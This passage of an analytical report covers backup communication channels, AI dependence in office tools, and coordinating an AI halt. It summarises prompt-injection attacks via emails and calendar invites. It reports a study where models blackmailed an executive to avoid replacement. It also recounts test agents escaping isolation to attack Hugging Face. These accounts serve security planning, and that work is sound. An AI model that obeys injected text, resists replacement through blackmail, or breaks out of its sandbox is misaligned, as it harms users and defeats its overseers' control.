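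Disconnection also stops automatic data exchanges, which people may have to replace with phone calls. The company could need its fallback channels most at the last stage, when it has deliberately cut the most links. A sensible plan would state which channel takes over at each stage.

At the freight company, the rule might be that the analyst on duty can move the incident team to the second phones whenever she finds an administrator account doing something unexplained. She doesn't need permission, because a false alarm only inconveniences a few people for half an hour. Only the head of security or a named deputy can move the whole company, since that disrupts everyone's work and would probably alert the intruder. The analyst calls each member of the team on the second phone and posts nothing in the company chat.

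Someone must also have the authority to order the return to the normal service. After an outage, that person could wait until the service has been stable for an agreed time, which would have helped teams that went back to Slack too early in October 2025. After a compromise, an intruder may still be inside a stable service, so the team should stay off it until investigators are satisfied that the intruder has gone.

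The whole plan has to be readable without a login. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to keep a secure paper copy of their isolation plans. The Department of Energy suggests that the contact list include each partner's usual and fallback details. Paper goes out of date and people lose it, so every copy needs a date and an owner who replaces it. Any code words should be on a separate sheet.

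### Prove identity when a voice can be copied

In 2022, Rogers's technology chief could rely on his counterparts at Bell and TELUS to recognise his voice. A familiar voice is now poor evidence of identity, because software can imitate one from a short recording.

In 2024, a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the colleagues he saw and heard were fakes.

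An encrypted app doesn't solve this problem, because encryption protects a conversation with whoever holds the account, even an impostor. In June 2025, an impostor opened a Signal account in the name of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and left messages in an imitation of his voice. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers.

These cases don't show how common such calls are, or how often they succeed. But senior executives and officials, whose orders matter most in a crisis, often have hours of public recordings that someone could use to copy their voices.

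The simplest defence against a faked order is for the recipient to hang up, find the sender's number on the printed list and call back. A caller who has only copied the sender's voice or faked the number on the screen will not receive that call. The check is useless if the recipient dials a number the caller supplied, and it can fail if the attacker has persuaded the carrier to move the real number to another SIM card.

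The call-back line also has to be free of other calls. In a tabletop package for rural broadband companies, CISA (2024) describes an attack during which angry customers flood the call centre and refuse to hang up until their internet works. The scenario is invented, but if a company gave its public switchboard as the call-back number, calls to verify a message could plausibly be blocked in this way. A separate, unpublished line would avoid the problem.

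Code words work even if the attacker controls the phone number. Suppose the freight company prints numbered pairs of random words and hands them out in person. The depot manager gives the first word of pair 14, and the caller must answer with the second. Both then cross out the pair, so anyone who overheard the call can't reuse it. If the company drew each answer at random from 1,000 words, an impostor with one guess would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

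The Ferrari executive's question served much the same purpose as a code word, but an intruder who had been reading his email might have known the answer. Code words agreed in advance are safer as long as nobody stores them on the company network. They fail if someone photographs the sheet they are written on, so the company could require both a code word and a call-back for an order such as stopping every lorry. One check is probably enough for a routine update.

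### The drill of September 2026

The Department of Energy and E-ISAC offered organisations a September drill for trying part of such a plan. It needed no scenario, and the Department expected it to take about 15 minutes. The Department's *Connected Under Pressure* (2026) explains that the drill grew out of lessons from GridEx and from Clear Path, the Department's own exercise series. Those lessons included the need for better coordination, compatible systems with backups, and drills devoted to emergency channels.

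The Department suggested that the exercise involve at least two alternate two-way systems and two outside organisations. To make it harder, organisers could cut internet access or give no notice, in which case players also had to find the contact list and instructions. Players began each message by saying that it was an exercise.

In the basic version, email and internet-based systems counted as alternates, so a company that normally works in video meetings could have taken part by email and text message, on the phones its staff use every day. The no-internet option is much closer to what GridEx participants worried about.

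The Department of Energy's guide includes a completed sample worksheet for an imaginary gas company. In it, an employee reaches one contact by satellite phone and another by Skype, but his email to the state emergency centre fails because he has the wrong address, so he corrects his contact list. The Skype entry is now out of date because Microsoft closed its consumer Skype service in May 2025.

The Department does not appear to have published any results by early October 2026. Its feedback form was open until 9 October, but the Department uses the answers only to track participation, so even a later summary may not include the number of calls that got through.

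Two successful contacts are also a small sample. If each attempt had an 80% chance of success, both would succeed 64% of the time. Even if each had only a 50% chance, a quarter of organisations would reach both contacts and might conclude that their plan worked.

The US Environmental Protection Agency planned a different test for water utilities on 8 July 2026. According to WaterISAC's *EPA to Conduct 2026 National Cyber Drill Focused on Operating Without Telecommunications* (2026), utilities would practise keeping water services going by hand with little or no email, internet telephony, cloud services or remote control. This drill tests how much an organisation can do without communicating, rather than whether it can restore contact, as in the energy drill. A waterworks that can run for a day without instructions depends less on restoring contact, because far fewer of its calls need to get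 through.

CISA also encourages operators to start small. In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, Matthew Rogers, an industrial control specialist at the agency, suggests first testing whether employees can communicate by backup methods. HSToday's *Bridging the Cyber-Physical Divide* describes an even smaller step, a five-minute discussion at the start of a shift about what staff would do if a system were down. Several participants in the discussions behind the article had never considered such questions.

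But small tests can give false confidence. Matthew Rogers warns that operators don't know whether a plan works until they have tried it on the whole system. One reason, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, is that disconnecting one vital system may not expose every dependency. For example, the freight company's second phones might work in a test because the staff directory is still online and someone can look up a number in it.

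After each drill, the plan's owner should assign every problem to a named person with a deadline. The owner should then repeat any call that failed, because updating a phone number on the list does not show that the new number works.

### What guidance and law require

Most official advice on fallback channels is voluntary. In their joint guidance of September 2026, CISA and its partners advise service providers to set up backup methods, such as radios, phone trees, conference lines and out-of-band channels, and to test them regularly. This advice is one item in a guide mostly about explaining outages to customers and the public. The agencies don't say how often to test the backup or how independent it must be.

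CI Fortify sets harsher conditions for operators to plan for. CISA launched its part of the initiative in May 2026, modelling it on Australian advice from the previous year. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA told operators to assume that telecoms, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable in a conflict, and that attackers will have some access to their industrial networks. CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation for weeks to months.

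CISA (2026) announced the more detailed isolation guidance on 28 July. The guidance contains many "must" statements, but the agencies describe them as best practice and refer operators to their own country's law for binding duties. CISA has started assessing whether operators can isolate and recover their systems, and is preparing separate guidance on recovery. The regional offices that will do much of the assessment work have lost staff, so covering many operators may take a while.

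The agency also plans to extend priority calling to newer mobile networks and commercial satellites, and to invest in encrypted infrastructure for emergency communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. Operators can't yet include these improvements in a plan because they are still only intentions.

The 2022 text of the European Union's NIS2 directive goes further, requiring the organisations it covers to include "secured emergency communication systems within the entity, where appropriate" in their security measures. ENISA counts 18 critical sectors under the directive, including energy, transport and health. Each member state must write the requirements into national law.

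The phrase "where appropriate" lets an organisation argue that its risks don't justify a separate system. "Within the entity" covers the analyst's call to her chief executive, but doesn't clearly cover her call to a supplier or a competitor. Other parts of the directive deal with crisis management and supply-chain security, so a regulator might still expect a plan for those calls.

The directive is stricter about the national teams that help organisations respond to cyber incidents. These teams must avoid single points of failure in their communication channels and have several ways to contact others and be contacted at all times. A company could satisfy the rule on internal systems and still have no tested way to reach its national team, even if the team's own phones are working.

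It would need to reach that team quickly, because NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of an organisation becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The team's phone number should be on the printed list. NIS2 also requires senior managers to approve and oversee the security measures, and countries must make it possible to hold those managers liable for breaches of the rules.

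The most specific rule applies to the North American grid. NERC's standard COM-001-3 requires reliability coordinators and the main grid operators to have an alternative way for people to talk that uses different infrastructure from their everyday one. They must test it at least once a month. If a test fails, they have two hours to start repairs or designate a replacement.

This rule is binding and requires both independence and practice. But it requires only an ordinary means of communication for power station operators and local distribution companies, so it does not guarantee grid operators a second way to reach the power stations they need to restart a dead grid.

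### Calling 40 organisations

Suppose a coordinator must phone 40 organisations with the same instruction, and each attempt takes three minutes whether or not it succeeds. One caller would need 120 minutes to try each organisation once.

A calling tree is faster. The coordinator calls six organisations, and each of these calls up to six more. The tree can reach 42 organisations (6 + 36), which is enough to cover all 40. The coordinator finishes after 18 minutes, and the last organisation it calls needs at most another 18, so the whole tree finishes within 36 minutes.

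The tree is more vulnerable to failed calls, though. If each call succeeds 80% of the time, the single caller reaches 32 of the 40 organisations on average. The tree's first six calls reach an average of 4.8. Each of the other 34 organisations gets the message only if two calls succeed, one to its branch and one from it, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). That adds about 21.8, for a total of about 27.

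At least one of the first six calls fails about 74% of the time, and each such failure cuts off five or six more organisations. The coordinator can fix this by taking over the missed branch. A single branch needs at most six calls, which the coordinator can make between minutes 18 and 36, while the others are calling, so the tree takes no longer than before. If two branches fail and the coordinator handles both alone, the calls could continue until minute 54. As long as someone calls every organisation on the missed branches, the average number reached returns to 32.

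Reassignment only works if the coordinator knows that a call has failed, so leaving a voicemail can't count as reaching someone. Callers on each branch should also report which organisations they reached. These reports need a separate line, because the coordinator may be on the phone throughout.

Repeating the failed calls would also help. If a second attempt also succeeded 80% of the time, a single caller would reach about 38 of the 40 but would need 24 more minutes on average. That success rate is probably optimistic, since someone whose phone network is down at 3:00 will often still be out of reach at 3:30.

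If identity checks add two minutes to each call, the single caller needs 200 minutes and the tree up to 60. In the tree, most organisations hear the instruction from another organisation instead of from the coordinator, so each branch needs a written script to keep the instruction from changing as it is passed on. Each branch also needs its own code words, so that if one branch loses its sheet, the coordinator has to replace the words for at most seven organisations, not all 40.

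### What an assessor can measure

An assessor who asks whether a company has a fallback plan will usually hear yes. Three measurements from a drill are more informative.

| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to switch | Minutes from the start of the simulated problem until everyone needed for the first decision has confirmed contact on the fallback | The clock starts only when someone orders the switch, which hides slow detection |
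| Share of contacts reached | People who repeat the instruction back within the time limit, divided by everyone on the list | Counting voicemails, or leaving out wrong numbers |
| Share of messages authenticated | Instructions that recipients checked by the agreed method before acting, divided by all the instructions they acted on | A drill with no forged messages can't show whether the checks stop an impostor |

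It helps to divide the time to switch into noticing the problem, deciding to move and making contact. Rogers would have scored badly on making contact in 2022, when it took nearly five hours to distribute SIM cards. To test how a team responds to a compromised channel, the assessor can leave the primary channel working and plant a clue, such as an unfamiliar account in the incident chat, then time how long the team keeps using the channel.

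To test authentication, the assessor could mix two forged orders with 20 genuine ones. The assessor should count both the forgeries that players accept and the genuine orders they refuse, because a depot manager who rejects every call would accept no forgeries but would also fail to act on genuine orders in an emergency.

The three numbers should appear together, because improving one can make another worse. A team can switch faster by skipping identity checks, or report a high share of authenticated messages because it reached only the few people who had their code sheets with them.

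A single drill rarely includes enough calls to estimate reliably how often contacts answer. If contacts answered 90% of the time, 29 calls in a row would succeed slightly less than 5% of the time. An organisation would therefore need about 29 consecutive successes to claim with much confidence that it reaches more than nine contacts in ten. Calling eight contacts every three months would produce 32 results in a year, although repeated calls to the same helpful colleague are weaker evidence than calls to different people at different hours.

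## How far do communication and scheduling tools now depend on AI?

The freight company's table of channels has columns for power, carrier, login, device and contact list. By late 2026, it could use another for AI. An AI-mediated tool is a communication or scheduling tool in which an AI model sorts, writes, summarises, translates, routes or arranges what people send one another, and many ordinary office products now fit that description. How far the company depends on the model comes down to what its staff could still do if the model stopped. There are three grades:

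- Optional: the tool works the same without AI. An employee who loses suggested replies types her own.
- Default: the tool still works, but people have to change their habits. A manager who has been reading only the summaries of long email threads has to read the threads.
- Necessary: the function stops. If a voice assistant answers a phone line and no employee can take over, callers reach nobody.

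The same product can have different grades in different offices. If a translation app fails, a depot with two fluent Polish speakers loses little, but a depot with none may be unable to talk to a Polish driver.

### Email, chat and meetings

Email providers used AI to filter messages long before they used it to write them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Brings Gemini AI Features to Gmail*, Gmail has about three billion users and has relied on AI for years to catch spam. Most of those users never chose the filter and have little reason to notice it until a message goes missing.

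The newer features are easier to see. ITPro's *Google is overhauling Gmail with new Gemini AI features* reports that Google made AI drafting and suggested replies free for everyone in January 2026. By June, Google had extended AI summaries of email to all users worldwide, according to Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026). Users can turn the summaries off, but doing so also cuts off Gemini, Google's AI model, from their other office apps.

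Google's settings page for Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Meet and Voice includes features that copy events from email into the calendar and that record, transcribe and summarise meetings and calls. All of these settings are off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK, Japan and Switzerland, so an employee in London may have to turn on a feature that is already running for a colleague in Chicago.

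Meeting notes are a good example of the default grade. If the AI note-taker fails, the meeting continues, but nobody may be writing down who agreed to shut off which server until someone notices and starts taking notes. Live captions can be necessary for a deaf participant, even though everyone else treats them as a convenience.

Calendars depend on AI less than they might appear to. Ordinary software can compare several people's diaries and find a free hour. An AI assistant can also exchange messages about the time and move other appointments. An employee can do both by hand, but more slowly.

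### Calls and phone networks

Some phones can now screen unknown callers before ringing. Apple added this feature to iPhones in September 2025, and Google's Pixel phones have a similar one. The phone asks the caller for a name and a reason for calling, then shows the answer to its owner. Screening is optional, but it could delay a call from one of the freight company's second phones, whose numbers most employees won't recognise. Saving those numbers in everyone's contacts beforehand would largely solve the problem.

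Emergency call centres have begun to use AI, mainly for less urgent work. Many US centres also answer their area's non-emergency line, and many are short of staff. Aurelian, an American start-up, sells a voice assistant that handles calls about things like noise and parking and passes urgent ones to a person. More than a dozen centres were customers by August 2025. Other suppliers sell live translation, which lets a dispatcher start asking questions before an interpreter joins the call.

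If the voice assistant stops, the calls go back to the dispatchers, who may already be busy with emergencies. The assistant is therefore a default use as long as the centre has enough dispatchers. If a centre cut dispatcher posts because the assistant was working well, the assistant could become necessary without anyone having decided that it should.

Phone companies use AI to detect faults, adjust radio masts and save electricity. TM Forum, an industry body, rates network automation from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself. Several large operators are aiming for level 4. Conventional software still connects calls, so if a model that tunes the masts failed, the masts should keep working on their last settings. Problems would probably build up gradually, as traffic changed and engineers had to make the adjustments themselves. No operator appears to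 have published a test of how long its network would run well without the model.

### How many people use these tools

The best independent figures come from Gallup's surveys of US employees. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 52% used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and 15% used it daily. Of those who used AI at all, 51% used it for writing and editing, which works out to about 27% of all employees.

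Using AI for scheduling is much less common. Among frequent users, who make up 30% of employees, 21% used AI for tasks, scheduling or project management, compared with 9% of less frequent users. Together, these two groups make up about 8% of all employees, so the share who use AI for scheduling alone can be no higher than that.

Senior people use AI more than the average employee. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51% of leaders, 36% of managers and 26% of employees who manage nobody use AI frequently. The executives responders most need to reach in a crisis may therefore have the most habits to change.

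These surveys measure only the AI that people know they are using, so an employee whose email passes through an AI filter every day could truthfully answer that she never uses AI at work. No independent survey appears to measure how many organisations rely on AI for meeting notes, live translation, answering phones or running networks. Vendors publish customer numbers, but a customer may buy a tool for everyone and use it in only one department.

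### When AI services fail, does the mail still arrive?

AI services fail often enough that their outages can be used to test the grades. IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* cites a monitoring service that counted 45 incidents at OpenAI in the 90 days to late October 2026, an average of one every two days. Only one was major, and the median incident lasted just under two hours.

A partial Gemini outage on 10 June 2026 was a fairly clean test of whether Google's communication and scheduling tools depend on its AI. Half of all prompts to the Gemini app failed, for both consumers and business customers, according to Google (2026). More than six hours after the trouble began, Google's status dashboard, which also covers Gmail, Calendar, Chat and Meet, listed Gemini as the only affected product (Google, 2026). A status page can miss small faults, but it would probably have shown a general failure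 of Gmail.

Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, failed in the UK and elsewhere in Europe on 9 December 2025. The University of Bath's *Copilot* (2025), a notice that reproduces Microsoft's updates, shows the incident open for six and a half hours. ITdaily's *Microsoft resolved the outage in Copilot for European users* reports that the fault affected the Copilot features inside Microsoft's office apps as well as the web version. Neither account mentions trouble with email or calls, which suggests but doesn't confirm that they kept working.

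Slack (2026) reported that an outage on 9 April 2026 affected its assistant, Slackbot, other AI features, and workflows, which are automated routines that teams set up in Slack. A workflow might open an incident channel and invite the right engineers, with or without AI. Pingoru's *Slack incident* (2026), which copies the company's updates, reports that the outage lasted 11 and a half hours and was triggered by a problem in another company's infrastructure. It also lists "connectivity" as affected, so some people may have had trouble with ordinary messages too.

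A team that started its incident response with such a workflow would have had to remember the steps and do them by hand. That is manageable if the steps are on paper, but if the only person who knows them built the workflow two years ago and has since left, the team has come to depend on the workflow.

In the largest outage, on the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble at the same time. Walker (2026) called this unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives a separate explanation for each company: a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure fault at Anthropic and an outage at a Memphis computing centre run by SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. SpaceXAI apologised to partners who also use the centre, but nobody has confirmed a common cause.

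The failures also affected the interfaces that other companies use to build products on Claude and Grok. An email or meeting app that relied on one of them could have lost its AI features that morning. A company that had bought access to a second AI service as a backup might have lost both services.

During another outage that affected Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa's IT department told staff and students that it had not observed any direct effect on campus users. This may only mean that nobody had complained yet, but the department would have heard quickly if the university's email had stopped working.

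### When the filter fails

Spam filters are a harder case because they stand between the sender and the inbox. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) reports that Gmail's filter became overloaded on 24 January 2026. A brief error in one component triggered so many repeated checks that several other components were overwhelmed. Checks failed at a high rate for almost five hours.

Gmail delivered the mail anyway. Messages arrived up to about ten minutes late, some with a banner warning that Gmail had not scanned them, and Google found no lost email. If Google had designed Gmail to hold every message until the filter had checked it, delivery would have depended on the filter, and the same fault would have stopped the mail. Because Gmail delivered unscanned messages instead, dangerous ones were more likely to reach people during those five hours.

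A filter that keeps running but makes mistakes can harm communication more than one that stops. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (6 degradations at 2026-02-12 02:18)* (2026) shows that on 6 February 2026, Microsoft's status list included a fault that marked legitimate email as phishing and quarantined it. The university's *M365 Service Status (3 degradations at 2026-02-15 08:03)* (2026) includes an entry dated 13 February that marks the service as restored. A badly written rule can cause this fault as easily as an AI model can, so the incident doesn't establish a dependence on AI, but it shows how an urgent message could sit in quarantine for days while the sender believed it had arrived.

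### AI tools also depend on email

For almost 24 hours from 12 November 2026, most affected customers of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not open their mailboxes. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* traces this to a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July. When Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched to the gateway that Exchange used, the extra load helped trigger the defect. More than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding within two hours.

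NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". But the outage disrupted AI tools, with OpenAI and Anthropic both reporting errors in the connectors that let their assistants search a customer's Microsoft mail. An employee who couldn't open her inbox could not have relied on an assistant to find the emergency contact list in it.

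NDTV Profit says the outage knocked out Teams too, but IBTimes UK, which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report, says that chats and meetings worked for most of it. If IBTimes UK is right, many companies could still have coordinated by chat. Some British police forces had trouble with email and online reporting, and their national council told people with urgent concerns to phone.

Two other outages in 2026 each affected several tools at once. A fault in a shared login component affected Copilot, Exchange and Teams from 31 August, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft 365 outage explained*. Microsoft's email and AI assistant shared that login but did not depend on each other. On 30 May, Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Meet and Voice all had trouble for about 75 minutes, according to Google (2026). For a company that buys its mail, chat, meetings and AI from one supplier, dependence on that supplier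 is a bigger concern than dependence on the AI.

### Assistants that outsiders can mislead

An assistant that reads email also gives attackers a new way to compromise that email. The model receives its user's request and the messages as one body of text, so it can treat text in a stranger's message as instructions. In 2025, security researchers disclosed three cases of this in widely used products.

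In June, Aim Security reported that a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak information from the recipient's files and messages, even if the recipient didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. In July, a researcher with 0din, a bug-reporting programme run by Mozilla, showed that Gemini's summary of an email could include a false security warning planted by the sender. Google said it had seen no attacks of this kind and was strengthening its defences.

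In August, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security firm SafeBreach reported that calendar invitations could misdirect Gemini in the same way. In demonstrations, Gemini deleted appointments and operated lights and windows in a smart home. The researchers had told Google in February, and before they published, Google added filters for suspicious instructions and made Gemini ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions.

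In these cases, an attacker needed only to send the victim an email or an invitation, whereas Scattered Spider needed access to a company's accounts to read its response plans. The false summary is the most worrying for crisis communication, because a manager who reads only summaries would have no reason to doubt it. He could check it against the original, but summaries encourage people to stop opening originals.

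The fixes closed the routes that the researchers had found, but the underlying weakness remains. None of the three disclosures involved a known attack on a real organisation. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers might never be able to prevent such attacks completely, and advised them to limit the damage a misled assistant could do. For a team handling an incident, this could mean using an assistant that can read messages but cannot send or delete them.

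AI note-takers can expose calls held outside the company's own systems. Suppose the freight company's responders move to a separate video service, and someone's note-taker joins the call and emails a transcript to everyone's company address. The intruder, who has access to company email, can then read the transcript without attacking the video service.

### A simulated assistant that acted against its company

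In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined a different danger, which was what an assistant might do with a company's email when no outsider had misled it. Its researchers tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated company. In the main scenario, the model managed email and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The messages it read showed that an executive with different aims was going to replace it at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

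The researchers ran this scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the set-up, so the researchers adapted it for them. In that version, o3 tried blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

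The setting was highly artificial: the researchers had left the models few other ways to prevent their replacement and had put the damaging secret where it was easy to find. They said they knew of no case in which a model had behaved like this in real use. The artificiality may also have affected the models' behavior. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The results could therefore understate the danger in a real office, although such statements are not always a reliable guide to what a model believes.

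Anthropic has since reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, and the Claude models after it never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. That is a large improvement, but newer models also recognise tests more often, and the scenario had been public for months. Even if a model never attempts blackmail in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

The experiment suggests that what an office assistant can do depends on its permissions. A model that only drafts replies for an employee to approve could not have sent the blackmail message or cancelled the alert. The experiment is poor evidence of how often an assistant would act against its employer.

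### Which uses are hard to do without

The table grades each use by what an organisation would lose if the AI stopped. Most of the grades are judgements, because few of the outages affected only one use.

| Use | What people do if the AI stops | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and suggested replies | Write their own messages | Optional | About 27% of US employees use AI for writing and editing |
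| Scheduling | Compare diaries themselves | Optional | At most about 8% of US employees use AI for it |
| Summaries of email and chat | Read the originals | Default | No independent usage data |
| Meeting notes | Take notes by hand | Default | No independent usage data |
| Spam and phishing filters | Judge unchecked messages themselves | Default, if the provider still delivers mail | Gmail kept delivering in January 2026 |
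| Workflows that fail with AI features | Follow the steps by hand | Default; necessary if nobody knows the steps | Slack's outage in April 2026 |
| Live translation | Find an interpreter | Default; necessary if there is none | No independent usage data |
| Answering calls | Answer the phone | Default; necessary without enough staff | No independent usage data |
| Tuning phone networks | Adjust equipment by hand | Default, for an unknown time | No published test |

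AI can become necessary where it has replaced a person or a skill, and an outage of a few hours may not reveal this. A call centre can ask its dispatchers to stay late for one evening, but if its voice assistant were gone for a month, it would have to hire and train people.

The freight company could find out its own grades with little effort by turning off its optional AI features for a working day and writing down what went wrong. It would learn whether its managers can still follow a long thread and whether anyone remembers to take notes. It would learn less about the spam filter and the phone network, because its suppliers control those.

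## Would coordinating an AI halt depend on the AI being halted?

The people coordinating a halt could depend on the halted system in two ways. Their communication tools might run on it, so stopping it would cut them off, or the system might be able to read or change their messages. If neither is true, ordinary email and phone calls should be enough. The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems and OpenAI had to shut them down.

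### The messages a halt needs

Suppose a developer runs a model in data centres owned by three cloud companies in different countries. Halting the model takes five kinds of message, in this order.

| Message | Who sends it to whom | What it has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Whoever notices the problem, to the developer's staff on call | What the system did, when, and traces that other people could look for |
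| Decision | The person with authority to halt, to the staff who will carry it out | Which systems must stop, how soon, and who can reverse the order |
| Authenticated instruction | The developer or a regulator, to data-centre operators and other developers | The exact systems, the time, and proof that the order is genuine |
| Confirmation | Each recipient, back to the coordinator | What has stopped, what is still running, and how the recipient checked |
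| Continued contact | Everyone involved, for as long as the systems stay off | New discoveries, harm that the halt is causing, and the conditions for a restart |

The developer's staff know the system best and can usually stop it themselves. A cloud operator can cut power or network access even if the developer's controls have failed, but it may not know which machines run which model. Other developers need to know whether their models could do the same thing, and in a wider halt they will want proof that their competitors have stopped too. Regulators may have to order the halt or deal with its effects on the public. Foreign governments may have to protect victims or stop companies in their own countries.

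### Who told whom in July 2026

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant the agents, which are AI models that use tools and act over many steps, to work in isolation. But roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, a software store that OpenAI had provided, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

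The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August, with a few details from the inquiry and from Hugging Face.

| Date | What people noticed, or told one another |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted responders, who traced the activity to ExploitGym. Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
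| 5–6 July | After the agents' traffic had knocked out Artifactory, OpenAI rebuilt it and told its maker, JFrog, about a flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which locked them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
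| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compared what they had found and saw that they were probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the companies' first contact a day sooner, on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave earlier in August.

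The longest delays came before anyone decided to halt. On 27 June the alert reached people who could have stopped the test, and they let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified one the week before. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to a failed communication channel.

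The conversation of 17 July is the most instructive one for planning a halt. The two companies were already in touch, so a satellite phone would not have helped. OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. If the companies had compared these traces on the 17th, they might have made the connection sooner, although Hugging Face may not have found the server name by then.

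It isn't clear whether OpenAI's responders switched communication channels. OpenAI's account of the initial response lists whom it contacted but not how. Wijk and colleagues left OpenAI's response out of their inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that ended six days before the alert that led to the halt.

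### When ordinary channels are enough

The main model OpenAI halted was an internal research prototype that only a small number of its staff used. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products, so stopping the prototype is unlikely to have cut anyone off from email or chat. Many halts of unreleased models would probably be like this.

Such a halt mostly needs someone awake with the authority to order it and an accurate list of what to stop. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running that family of models was shut down. But on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version that had been handling a small amount of traffic. The confirmation would have been wrong even if every message about the shutdown had arrived on time, because nobody had that version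 on the list.

OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about before the restart on 7 July, but the next day agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. People coordinating a halt have to contact those who investigated the earlier warnings while systems are still off, since those investigators may know a reason not to restart.

OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring flags worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, it pages them at any hour, and if they cannot rule out danger within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. Together, these targets allow about an hour for what took five and a half hours on 19 July. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

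An automatic stop is a good solution when a communication channel fails, because nobody has to be reached before the halt. It suits a test that no customer relies on. It would be much riskier for a model that hospitals or phone networks depend on, because a false alarm could cut them off while the developer's staff were asleep.

### When the halt stops the coordinators' tools

Suppose millions of people use the halted model. The freight company would probably keep its email, but it might lose its phone line if a voice assistant built on the model answers the calls. Responders in the July incident used AI to work out what had happened, and that kind of dependence is easier to overlook.

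Hugging Face first spotted the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The company then used AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of the usual days. If a person needed 30 seconds for each action, reading them all would take about 142 hours, or nearly 24 hours each for a team of six.

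Hugging Face almost had to manage without this help, because the safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work when they detected real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. The effect on the responders was similar to that of a halt, since the commercial models were unavailable when they needed them. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that responders shouldn't assume their tools will work on real attack material.

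The dependence was even closer for Wijk and colleagues, who used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, to go through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied. Sol had also powered roughly 5% of the agents in the attack, so if OpenAI had halted every model involved, the investigators would have lost their main tool. They say the inquiry would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available.

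A halt can begin before anyone has done this kind of analysis. OpenAI began halting its tests on 19 July, before it knew of any link to Hugging Face. The analysis matters more later, when the coordinator has to find out who else to warn and whether anything is still running. Messages at that stage would probably be slower if the halt removed the responders' AI, even if every phone worked.

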